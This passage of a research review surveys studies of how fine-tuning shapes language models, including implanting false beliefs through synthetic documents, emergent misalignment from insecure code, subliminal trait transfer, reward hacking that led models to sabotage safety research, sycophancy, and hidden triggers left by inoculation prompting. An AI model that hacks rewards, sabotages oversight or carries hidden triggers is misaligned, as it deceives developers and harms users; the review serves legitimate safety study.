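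Networks often don't learn a rule like this. Freeborn fitted another network to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. It could predict the planet's position in the sky at dates between the observations, but it had no representation of an orbit. A version that assumed an elliptical orbit estimated its eccentricity, a measure of how stretched the ellipse is, at 0.096, close to the true value of 0.093. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. Freeborn thinks such collections are common because a flexible network can find them easily and training rewards accurate predictions whether or not they come from a single principle.

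The proposal would explain why some systems solve hard problems and then fail at easy ones, while treating both the successes and the failures as real. But any mixture of success and failure can look like fractured understanding after the fact. To test the idea, researchers would have to identify a network's fragments first and then use them to predict which changes to a problem will cause mistakes.

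Freeborn also sets a high standard, which most people's understanding wouldn't meet, by comparing networks with scientific theories that derive many facts from a few principles. A person who can catch a ball may be unable to describe its path, and a diner can know that a dish was harmless and still find it revolting. Fragmentation therefore distinguishes machines from people only if the machines' fragmentation is worse or of a different kind.

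Freeborn leaves language models for later work because they raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a model understands language, and whether this gives it an understanding of the world. A model with fractured knowledge of stoves might correctly predict that the child burned her hand, but still give the wrong answer when asked whether a pan that has been on the stove is safe to pick up.

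## Do models learn what their training data implies, or only what it shows?

People can act on things they have only read. Someone who reads that a hotel's staff speak only German can greet them in German on arrival, without ever having been rewarded for speaking German there. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a language model can do the same with text it was fine-tuned on. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then gave the model Pangolin's name and a question in English, without the description, and checked whether it replied in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. A model that succeeds is using information from its training that isn't in the prompt, which the team called out-of-context reasoning.

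Training on 300 copies of each description had almost no effect. The model did what the descriptions said at most 6% of the time, against 2% before training, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 different wordings instead, the figure rose to 17%. The Law of Exercise doesn't explain this increase, since each chatbot's name appeared with its task just as often in both cases. Perhaps a model can predict a repeated sentence by memorising it word for word, whereas different wordings have only the fact in common. Even small models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

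In a harder version, the model had to combine two facts from separate documents: that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model got only 9% right across all the tasks, but with one prompt GPT-3 usually replied in German when asked to answer as Latent's assistant. This resembles sensory preconditioning in rats, and a chain of two associations could lead from Latent to Pangolin to German. But such a chain should make the model write the word "German" rather than reply in German. To explain the replies, an associationist would have to add that German sentences often follow a mention of the language in the pretraining text.

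The text a model is trained on can also affect what it learns from reward. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a smaller model on the descriptions, but left out the description of Pangolin for one copy. They then asked both for film reviews, and gave a small reward for a positive review and a much larger one for a review in German. The copy trained on the Pangolin description soon wrote in German 88% of the time, while the other never learned that German earned the larger reward. After this training, the first copy tended to use German even when the prompt named another chatbot, so its behaviour had become more like a habit.

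*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) taught models longer procedures in this way. The models read the code of many short programs but saw worked examples for only some of them. They could then often work out what the other programs would produce. For one model, reading a program's code helped about as much as seeing 100 worked examples. The models were still more reliable when the code was in their input. They also needed the worked examples of other programs, because learning to predict a program's text doesn't by itself teach a model to run it.

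Models can also infer what explains the examples they learn from. *Out-of-Context Abduction*, as its title suggests, concerns inferences of this kind, and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies how they come about. In one task, a model learned the distances and directions from real cities to a place labelled only with a code such as "City 12345". It could then sometimes name the place and answer questions about it, although no single distance was enough to identify it.

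The mechanism behind this apparent reasoning from scattered clues was simple. Fine-tuning had mostly added a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the network's internal activity in one direction. Training such a vector directly, without changing the weights, worked at least as well on most of the tasks. In a model trained to choose safe options over risky ones, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represented the concept and that training only made it more active. This is close to Fodor's idea that experience triggers concepts a person already has.

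### Teaching a model false facts

Researchers also use fine-tuning to make models believe false statements. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a false statement is true, and researchers train another model on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models each trained on 10,000 documents about one such statement. When a user argued with them, these models stuck to the statement more than models that were given it in a prompt.

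"Believe" here means that a model answers a range of questions as if the statement were true. The model may only be playing a role, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. The method sometimes fails, especially with implausible statements. A Bayesian learner would resist these because it gives them a low prior, but an associative learner might resist them too, because new links have to compete with old ones.

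People usually consider who is making a claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models were affected little by whether the documents seemed to come from a credible source. It mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the false fact directly. Berglund and colleagues had found that GPT-3 could learn which of two invented news sources to follow. When one source had correctly described 75% of the chatbots that the model could check, the model repeated that source's description of a new chatbot 92% of the time. Models may therefore be influenced more by a source's record than by its reputation.

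In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that described a claim and warned that it was untrue, and the models came to believe it anyway. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold medal in 2024. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on these documents thought Sheeran would easily beat a user who ran the distance in 12 seconds. Models were less likely to believe the claim when the documents named the real winner, but they still showed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average across six claims.

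An association would behave much like this, because the link between Sheeran and the medal grows whenever the two appear together, whatever the sentence says about them. In Peters and Gawronski's experiments, by contrast, people who knew that a description of a stranger was the opposite of the truth judged the stranger accordingly. But the model also inferred what the claim would mean for a race that no document had described, which takes more than linking a name with a medal. A simple behaviourist theory would predict only that the model fails to learn that the statement is false, and a simple semantic theory only that it reasons from the statement as if it were true.

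### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a more basic gap in what fine-tuning teaches, as models trained on a fact in one order failed to recall it in the other. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When the training sentences put the description first, the model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it produced the description from the name 50% of the time. When tested in the opposite direction from its training, it scored about 0%, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on several wordings of each fact didn't help this time, and neither did including other facts in both orders. Models could answer in either direction when the fact was in their input.

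The loss function shows how this can happen. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne raises

log p(*Abyssal Melodies* | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of)

and this says nothing about the probability of the name given the title. The name becomes more likely only if the change in the weights happens to help in that direction too. Most animals fail Sidman's test of symmetry in a similar way, while people usually pass it.

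Failing to reverse a sentence is not always a mistake. For example, every stove is an appliance, but not every appliance is a stove. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only cases where the relation has a valid inverse, as "composed" does in "was composed by".

Models also showed signs of the same problem with facts they had learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in the training text.

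The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% of reversed questions right on a task where Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

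Ordinary next-word training still produces the reversal curse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) again found scores near 0% on reversed questions, even though many other facts in the training data appeared in both directions. A model that learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides got 86.4% right on invented celebrities. An ordinary language model got 45% when it read each sentence with gaps before predicting the full version. But if the team never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, the score fell to 0%.

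Even the successful models seemed to store each fact twice, once in each direction. The network's representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple probe did not reveal a consistent step from one to the other. A more complicated connection might exist, but the evidence so far favours two separate links over one proposition that the model can use in either direction.

The contrast with in-context learning extends beyond this one failure. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models sometimes generalise better from information in their input than from the same information in training. The gap narrows when the conclusions a model draws in context are added to its training data. A model can therefore fail to make an inference during training that it is able to make in context.

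### Insecure code and bad advice

Sometimes a model learns far more than its training examples show. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't warn about them. When asked about other things, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving against the developers' intentions.

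The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how widespread the effect was.

In the most informative part of the experiment, a control, another copy of the model trained on the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Neither this copy nor one trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the results differed because of what each answer implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is probably careless or malicious, whereas someone who writes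 the same program for a security class is being helpful.

This favours a meaning-based account because identical answers had different effects depending on what the user had asked for. If training only strengthened the writing of insecure code, and this spread to other bad behaviour, it should have spread in both cases, since Thorndike's law doesn't take into account the reason for a response.

An associationist can reply that the request is a cue. When a user asks for flawed code, the model already predicts it, so there is less prediction error to drive any wider change, as in blocking. Training can also tie the insecure code to the teaching request, so that it doesn't affect behaviour elsewhere. Inoculation prompting deliberately uses a similar effect. But the requests in the control were worded in many ways, and the model had to represent their meaning to predict insecure code from all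 of them. The associative explanation therefore works best if the cues are the meanings of the requests.

Later results support the idea that the learning was partly tied to its setting. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, so the new wording alone did not cause the misalignment. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned. The control had therefore removed most of the broad misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some remained that the usual questions did not reveal.

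The same team trained models on a mixture of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the team asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The behaviour had spread from fish recipes to other topics involving fish and the sea, and from poison to other kinds of harm. Word associations could explain the spread to other fish topics, since "fish" and "fishing" often occur together, but the spread to other kinds of harm is harder to explain without some representation of harm.

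Mixing benign conversations into the insecure code had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the model had to answer in a template that looked like code. This resembles renewal, in which an extinguished fear returns in the room where the animal learned it.

### How far does similarity explain it?

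Emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Misalignment also came late, and the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the task of writing insecure code by the last point before it appeared. A model can therefore learn this task without becoming broadly misaligned, and the wider change comes with further training.

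*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation much like Pearce's, in which responses spread by similarity. Li and colleagues collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity on each prompt and its average activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

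Some of this may reflect how much freedom a prompt leaves the model. Open-ended requests were closer to the three sets of bad advice the team used, and also give a model more ways to answer badly. However, the team did not find such a strong relation for insecure code.

Li and colleagues also compared the same content written as advice and as code. The code version produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. Format should matter less if the model had simply concluded that it was malicious. Li and colleagues also argue against the view that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona, because when they used prompts to bring out such a persona instead, the harmfulness of the answers showed no relation to distance.

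Similarity offers a good explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't require an inference, but it doesn't easily explain the teaching control. A message about preparing a class is, if anything, more like ordinary conversation than a bare coding task is, so one might expect more misalignment to carry over to ordinary questions, but less did. Li and colleagues also measure similarity in the network's representations, which pretraining has organised partly by meaning. Their theory is therefore closer to Gilpin's, in which a response spreads between words that share features of meaning, than to one based on how things look.

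The content of the training data also seems to affect which kind of misalignment appears. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations. It notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Other examples don't involve harm. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names went on to behave in general as if it were from that century. A reader could infer the date from the names, but old bird names also tend to appear in text alongside other old-fashioned things, so this result fits both theories.

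### A taste for owls, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the opposite case in 2025. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, so a person reading the numbers would learn nothing about owls. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning.

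Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights, under suitable conditions, in a direction similar to the one the teacher's weights had moved in.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows how this can work. Suppose both weights start at 0, the network's liking for owls is u, and the number it writes is u + v. Training the teacher to like owls raises u to 0.2, so it now writes 0.2. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and trains to write 0.2. Gradient descent raises each weight to 0.1, because both affect the number equally. The student's liking for owls is now 0.1, although it trained only on a number. If its liking for owls had depended instead on a third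 weight that didn't affect the number, that liking would have stayed at 0.

The argument also works for larger networks. Let Δ be the small change in weights that produced the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

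Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, as long as the changes are small and both models started in the same place.

Later work looked for the signal in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews several proposals. One is that most of the signal is in the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different things. Another is that some numbers are tied to particular animals inside the model, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely.

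Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. In one of their models, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the vectors for these animals directly did not change its preferences either. Students could also learn meaningless random vectors.

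Sharing a starting point makes transfer much stronger, but it isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many small models and counted how often a student liked the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student came from the same model, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of less than 1 point. The two-weight example doesn't explain these weaker cases, but they may occur because models that learn from similar text come to connect numbers and animals in partly similar ways.

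In some models, the frequencies of the numbers were enough to produce much of the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number was about as common as it had been at the start of the teacher's sequences. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order matters more in some models than in others.

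Subliminal learning is also unreliable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the transfer of individual traits varies a lot, although related traits tend to transfer together. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, show that a trait can also pass to a student through the scores another model gives it, but this worked for only some traits.

The training data never paired the numbers with owls, so this isn't conditioning in the usual sense. The connection between them was already in the weights. The student also can't have inferred the preference from the meaning of the numbers, which had nothing to do with owls.

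### What makes gradients overlap?

Gradients are involved in all these results, including those that seem to depend on meaning. If g₁ is the gradient of the log-probability of one answer and g₂ that of another, a small training step on the first changes the log-probability of the second by about

η g₁ · g₂

The second answer becomes more likely if the gradients point in similar directions. The two theories explain this similarity differently, so the formula can't be used to choose between them. In subliminal learning, the similarity comes mainly from how one model's weights happen to be arranged. In emergent misalignment, insecure code and dangerous medical advice may have similar gradients because the model represents both as harming someone who asked for help.

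Giving the same training data to unrelated models can help separate these explanations. An effect should persist across models if it depends on what the text means, and mostly disappear if it depends on one model's weights. Number sequences usually lose most of their effect when the model changes. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a large Qwen model misaligned, which suggests that the code's content matters, although most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not respond consistently. An effect shared across models could still come from association, because different models can learn the same associations from similar text.

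A stricter test keeps the answers the same and changes the reason for them. The clearest example is the teaching control, in which the user asks for insecure code for a class. The chatbot that replied in German after reading only English descriptions also depended on the content of its training text, since it had no German replies to copy. Subliminal learning, by contrast, requires only overlapping gradients. Without the teaching control, the spread of misalignment from insecure code would fit both the behaviourist and the semantic explanations.

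The reversal curse and the failure to learn from "false" are easier to explain with links, but they show only that models trained to predict the next word often miss part of what a sentence says, not that they miss all of it. To explain the teaching control without meaning, an associationist would have to show that the teaching requests reduce the overlap between the gradients for insecure code and for other harmful answers, and that they do so because of some feature other than what the user asks for.

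## Why does telling a model to misbehave in training limit what it learns?

Betley's team found that training on insecure code did far less harm when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code. Developers use this effect deliberately in inoculation prompting. They edit the training examples to include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, train the model as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

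In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this with a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered other questions the same way. They repeated the training with the same answers, but put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem. When tested without that sentence, the trained model replied in English, often still in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals during training, the model learned to write Spanish with almost no capitals.

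On a simple reading of the Law of Exercise, this shouldn't happen, because the model practises Spanish just as often with the instruction as without it. The loss function may explain why it does. Training pushes the model towards the correct word with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the instruction raises the probability that the model starts its answer in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.95. The push towards Spanish then falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals stays about as strong.

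Inoculating a model against one trait can also weaken its learning of the other. GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less well when the team inoculated it against Spanish, though a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not have this problem.

### Inoculating against bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, on answers that exploit how they are graded, and on odd tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. All three caused some misalignment. A single sentence telling the model that it was malicious and evil greatly reduced the misalignment in each case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

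The content of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, telling the model that its code often had subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded placebo, which mentioned only that users often asked for code, did not. An instruction can also get its meaning from earlier training. The team taught a model that a character called Bob spoke Spanish and another, Alice, wrote in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish about as well as naming the language did, but telling it that it was Alice worked less well against capitals.

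In another paper published the same month under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that taught something useful along with something unwanted. In one of their four settings, a small model learned programming from fake solutions, which passed the test shown in the question but failed on other inputs. When the training instruction asked for such code, the model learned to write correct solutions more often and fake ones less often. With two of the four instructions that asked for such code, it even became better at programming than before training, although every training example was a fake. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to write in a particular programming language, worked much less well.

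Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to protect better, as expected from the loss function, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth case, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, but some still worked, perhaps because that model was poor at following instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct protected much better than one to "respond as if" it was.

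### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated, for example by writing a program that stops before any test can fail. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own models. Models that learned to hack programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, and some sabotaged safety research. The team then compared the effects of adding five different instructions, which varied with the instruction's content. Models told during training that the hacking was acceptable still hacked, but their misalignment did not spread in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

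In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. When an instruction in training described cheating as acceptable, they still cheated but were otherwise about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. An earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, so the method doesn't work in every model or setting.

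### Reframing and conditionalisation

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for inoculation. One, called reframing, is that the instruction changes what the bad behaviour implies about the model. If the instruction asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the assistant follows instructions. Betley's team gave a similar meaning-based explanation for the teaching control.

The other explanation is conditionalisation, in which the model learns the bad behaviour in full but ties it to the instruction. Skinner's rat learned to press a lever when a light was on, so someone who watched it only in the dark could wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing. Similarly, a model may behave well only because the instruction is missing.

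The two explanations predict different results. If reframing is right, only instructions that account for the behaviour should work, and the model should retain less misalignment. If conditionalisation is right, any fixed cue should work, and the behaviour should return when the cue does.

### Do irrelevant instructions work?

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, added irrelevant sentences, such as facts about the planets, to the training data in seven set-ups based on the two original papers. These sentences suppressed learned traits strongly in one set-up and moderately in four. The results were unclear in the programming set-up. In the Spanish and capitals set-up, the sentences instead made the traits carry over better to new questions.

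Ordinary inoculation also suppressed traits it was not aimed at. In one set-up, the training answers were playful and in French, but the instruction asked only for playfulness. The trained model was less playful and also used less French. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of wordings of the instruction, most of the French came back, but only a little of the playfulness did. In most of the other set-ups, though, varying the wording brought back the unwanted trait too, and with insecure code it removed the protection altogether. Conditionalisation predicts this, because a fixed sentence is a more reliable cue than one that keeps changing.

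Some instructions may work simply because they describe exactly what every training answer does. A model given such an instruction already answers that way, so it has almost nothing left to learn, good or bad. Riché and Warncke think this happened with some of the instructions in their experiments, though they trained each model only once. They still believe that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the unwanted trait.

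In other experiments, irrelevant instructions did little. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers from an "evil" persona. Instructions to be evil protected the model, but random sentences and instructions about other traits gave no real protection. The team picked one of five instructions at random for each example, which may have made it harder for the model to use any of them as a cue.

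*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also finds that relevant instructions reduce misalignment more than placebos do. The paper tests three models with 6.9 billion weights each, and reports that strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present during the test. Conditionalisation alone can't easily explain this, because the return of the cue should have brought back the behaviour.

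### What remains inside the model

If a model shows its misalignment only when a prompt contains a certain cue, its answers to other prompts can be the same as those of a model that never became misaligned. A preregistered experiment from 2026 therefore also examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The researcher fine-tuned copies of it on bad medical advice with different instructions, then removed the instructions and asked the copies 41 questions unrelated to medicine.

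| Instruction during training | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| One sentence calling the model malicious | 3.6% |
| Neutral facts | 14.3% |
| 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious sentence | 16.7% |

The original model gave 3.7% misaligned answers, so the malicious sentence removed nearly all the visible effect of the training. Meaning and fixed wording both seem to have contributed. The neutral facts, which had no relevant meaning, reduced misalignment by more than half, as did the paraphrases, which had no fixed wording. The malicious sentence, which had both relevant meaning and fixed wording, reduced it the most.

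To measure the misalignment that remained inside the model, the researcher found a direction in the network's activity that distinguished the misaligned copy from the original. Removing this direction made the misaligned copy behave much better, so it had some influence on the answers. Once the researcher allowed for how well each instruction had suppressed the behaviour, the instruction's meaning made no difference to how much of this direction remained. This counts against reframing, but the measure partly reflects ordinary medical training, since a copy trained on good medical advice moved in the same direction.

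In a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, the researcher gave each copy its training instruction again. The copy trained with the malicious sentence had shown almost no sign of having learned to give bad medical advice when tested without it, but with the sentence restored, its advice was as bad as the unprotected copy's. It had fully learned to give bad medical advice but had tied that behaviour to the instruction.

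The broader misalignment is harder to interpret. When the malicious sentence was restored, the same copy gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time on a smaller set of questions. The original model did so 39.7% of the time with that sentence, so the training had not increased the sentence's effect. The copy trained with neutral facts gave misaligned answers 22.6% of the time when such facts were included again, compared with 0.2% for the original model. Training with these irrelevant statements had therefore created a hidden trigger, and some factual statements not used in that training could also activate it.

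### Hidden triggers after inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a cue related to the training. They found it after ordinary inoculation too. Some harmless instructions set off misbehaviour in their models, and so did some that meant the opposite of the inoculation instruction. In one experiment, uninoculated models trained on a hidden Hitler persona identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time without the inoculation instruction, but nearly always with it.

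Conditional misalignment was weaker when the training was more like reinforcement learning. With the instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on wrong answers it had written itself, and 21.6% after training on another model's answers. For a different model, training on answers with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same final answers with the reasoning removed still reduced it to 6.3%. Anthropic's models train on their own answers and write out their reasoning, which may partly explain why inoculation worked well for them.

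It is hard to predict from wording alone which prompts will act as triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared prompts by the internal activity they produced just before the model answered. In a 7-billion-weight model inoculated against misalignment, prompts tended to bring back more misbehaviour when this activity was closer to the average during training, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. In models inoculated against capitals, internal similarity still predicted the behaviour's return well, while text similarity did not help predict it at all.

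This is like Pearce's theory that a response spreads according to similarity, but with similarity measured in the model's own representations. It also explains how a prompt with the opposite meaning can be a trigger, if the model represents both prompts as being about the same subject. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer of the network where the correlation was highest, so their figures may be somewhat too high. They also did not alter the network's activity to see whether it causes the behaviour.

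### What the instruction does to the gradient

Grant and colleagues looked at the training signal. Instructions to be evil lowered the loss on evil answers more than neutral instructions did, meaning the model was more likely to give those answers. Without an instruction, the gradient pushed the network's activity in a direction associated with evil, but a relevant instruction reduced this push to nearly zero. Both results fit the idea that the instruction "explains away" the behaviour, leaving less for training to change.

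However, removing the part of the gradient along the evil direction can't be the whole mechanism. When the team did this while training a model without any instruction, the model scored 78 out of 100 for evil, about the same as the 76 it scored after ordinary training. The instruction must also change the gradient in other directions, and Grant and colleagues did not find a complete explanation.

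They also compared inoculation with preventative steering, in which developers add a steering vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. Steering reversed the push towards evil, whereas inoculation only weakened it. Steering could also make an already evil model less evil, which inoculation could not. However, other researchers have seen inoculation reduce existing traits in different settings.

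### Inoculation without words

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, got a similar effect without an instruction, although reframing seems to require one that the model can interpret. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. They first trained one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. With that adapter attached and its weights fixed, they trained a second adapter on data that showed both the wanted and the unwanted trait. They then removed the first adapter and kept the second.

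The first adapter already produced the unwanted trait, so training put less pressure on the second to learn it. Across nine set-ups, the adapters were better on average than the other methods at keeping wanted traits while suppressing unwanted ones, although the uncertainty was too large to tell how much better. They also worked where instructions failed. For example, one model had to learn French from text written in a cipher that it couldn't yet use, so no instruction could make it produce the cipher. With adapters, it learned French without reliably learning the cipher. The simplest kind of adapter also left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than instructions did.

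An adapter contains no explanation of why a behaviour is acceptable, so inoculation can work without reframing. Reframing may still contribute when the model has an instruction to interpret.

### Changing the belief instead of the instruction

If a model's understanding of its situation protects it, giving it that understanding before training should work too. Jose and Stastny tested this by fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to speak favourably of hacking, kept to this view in debates, and approved more of its own hacks. But when it later learned to hack without being told to, it became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with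 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

The documents might have failed because the models already associated hacking with bad behaviour. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to connect hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to hack took on those views. Training on documents can therefore affect what a model later learns from reward, but here it seems to have added a new association more easily than it broke an old one.

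O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by combining documents with a cue. They invented a token (a unit of text) that had no previous meaning, and trained a model on documents in which AI systems behaved badly only in contexts marked by this token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token present and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had been fine-tuned with the same token but had not been trained on the documents. Misalignment on other topics fell from 41% to 17%.

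A marker with no learned meaning did little, so a fixed cue was not enough. The token may have worked where Jose and Stastny's attempt failed because it was in the input while the model was learning to misbehave, whereas a belief about hacking was only in the weights. But the method worked clearly in only one of three model sizes and did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting, and other cues could still bring back the misalignment.

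### Failure on sycophancy

Sycophancy in language models is the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Wichers and colleagues reported that most instructions to treat the user as correct, when given in training, reduced sycophancy. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* uses maths problems designed to prevent shortcuts to test what the models do instead of agreeing. When the instruction came after the user's message, agreement with false claims fell by 20.9 percentage points on average. Yet in every condition, the models rejected the false claim and gave the right answer less than 0.6% of the time. They refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

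This makes sense if inoculation reduces what a model learns from its examples. Being less ready to agree doesn't give a model the skill or habit of correcting people, which it has to learn some other way. A test that counts only agreement would miss this problem.

### The likeness to blocking

In inoculation, the instruction is like the noise that Kamin's rats already feared, and the model's general tendency to misbehave is like the light they then learned little about. The instruction already predicts the bad behaviour, so little error remains to strengthen the general tendency. The analogy is inexact because a network has no separate strengths for the instruction and the tendency, and the same weights can affect both.

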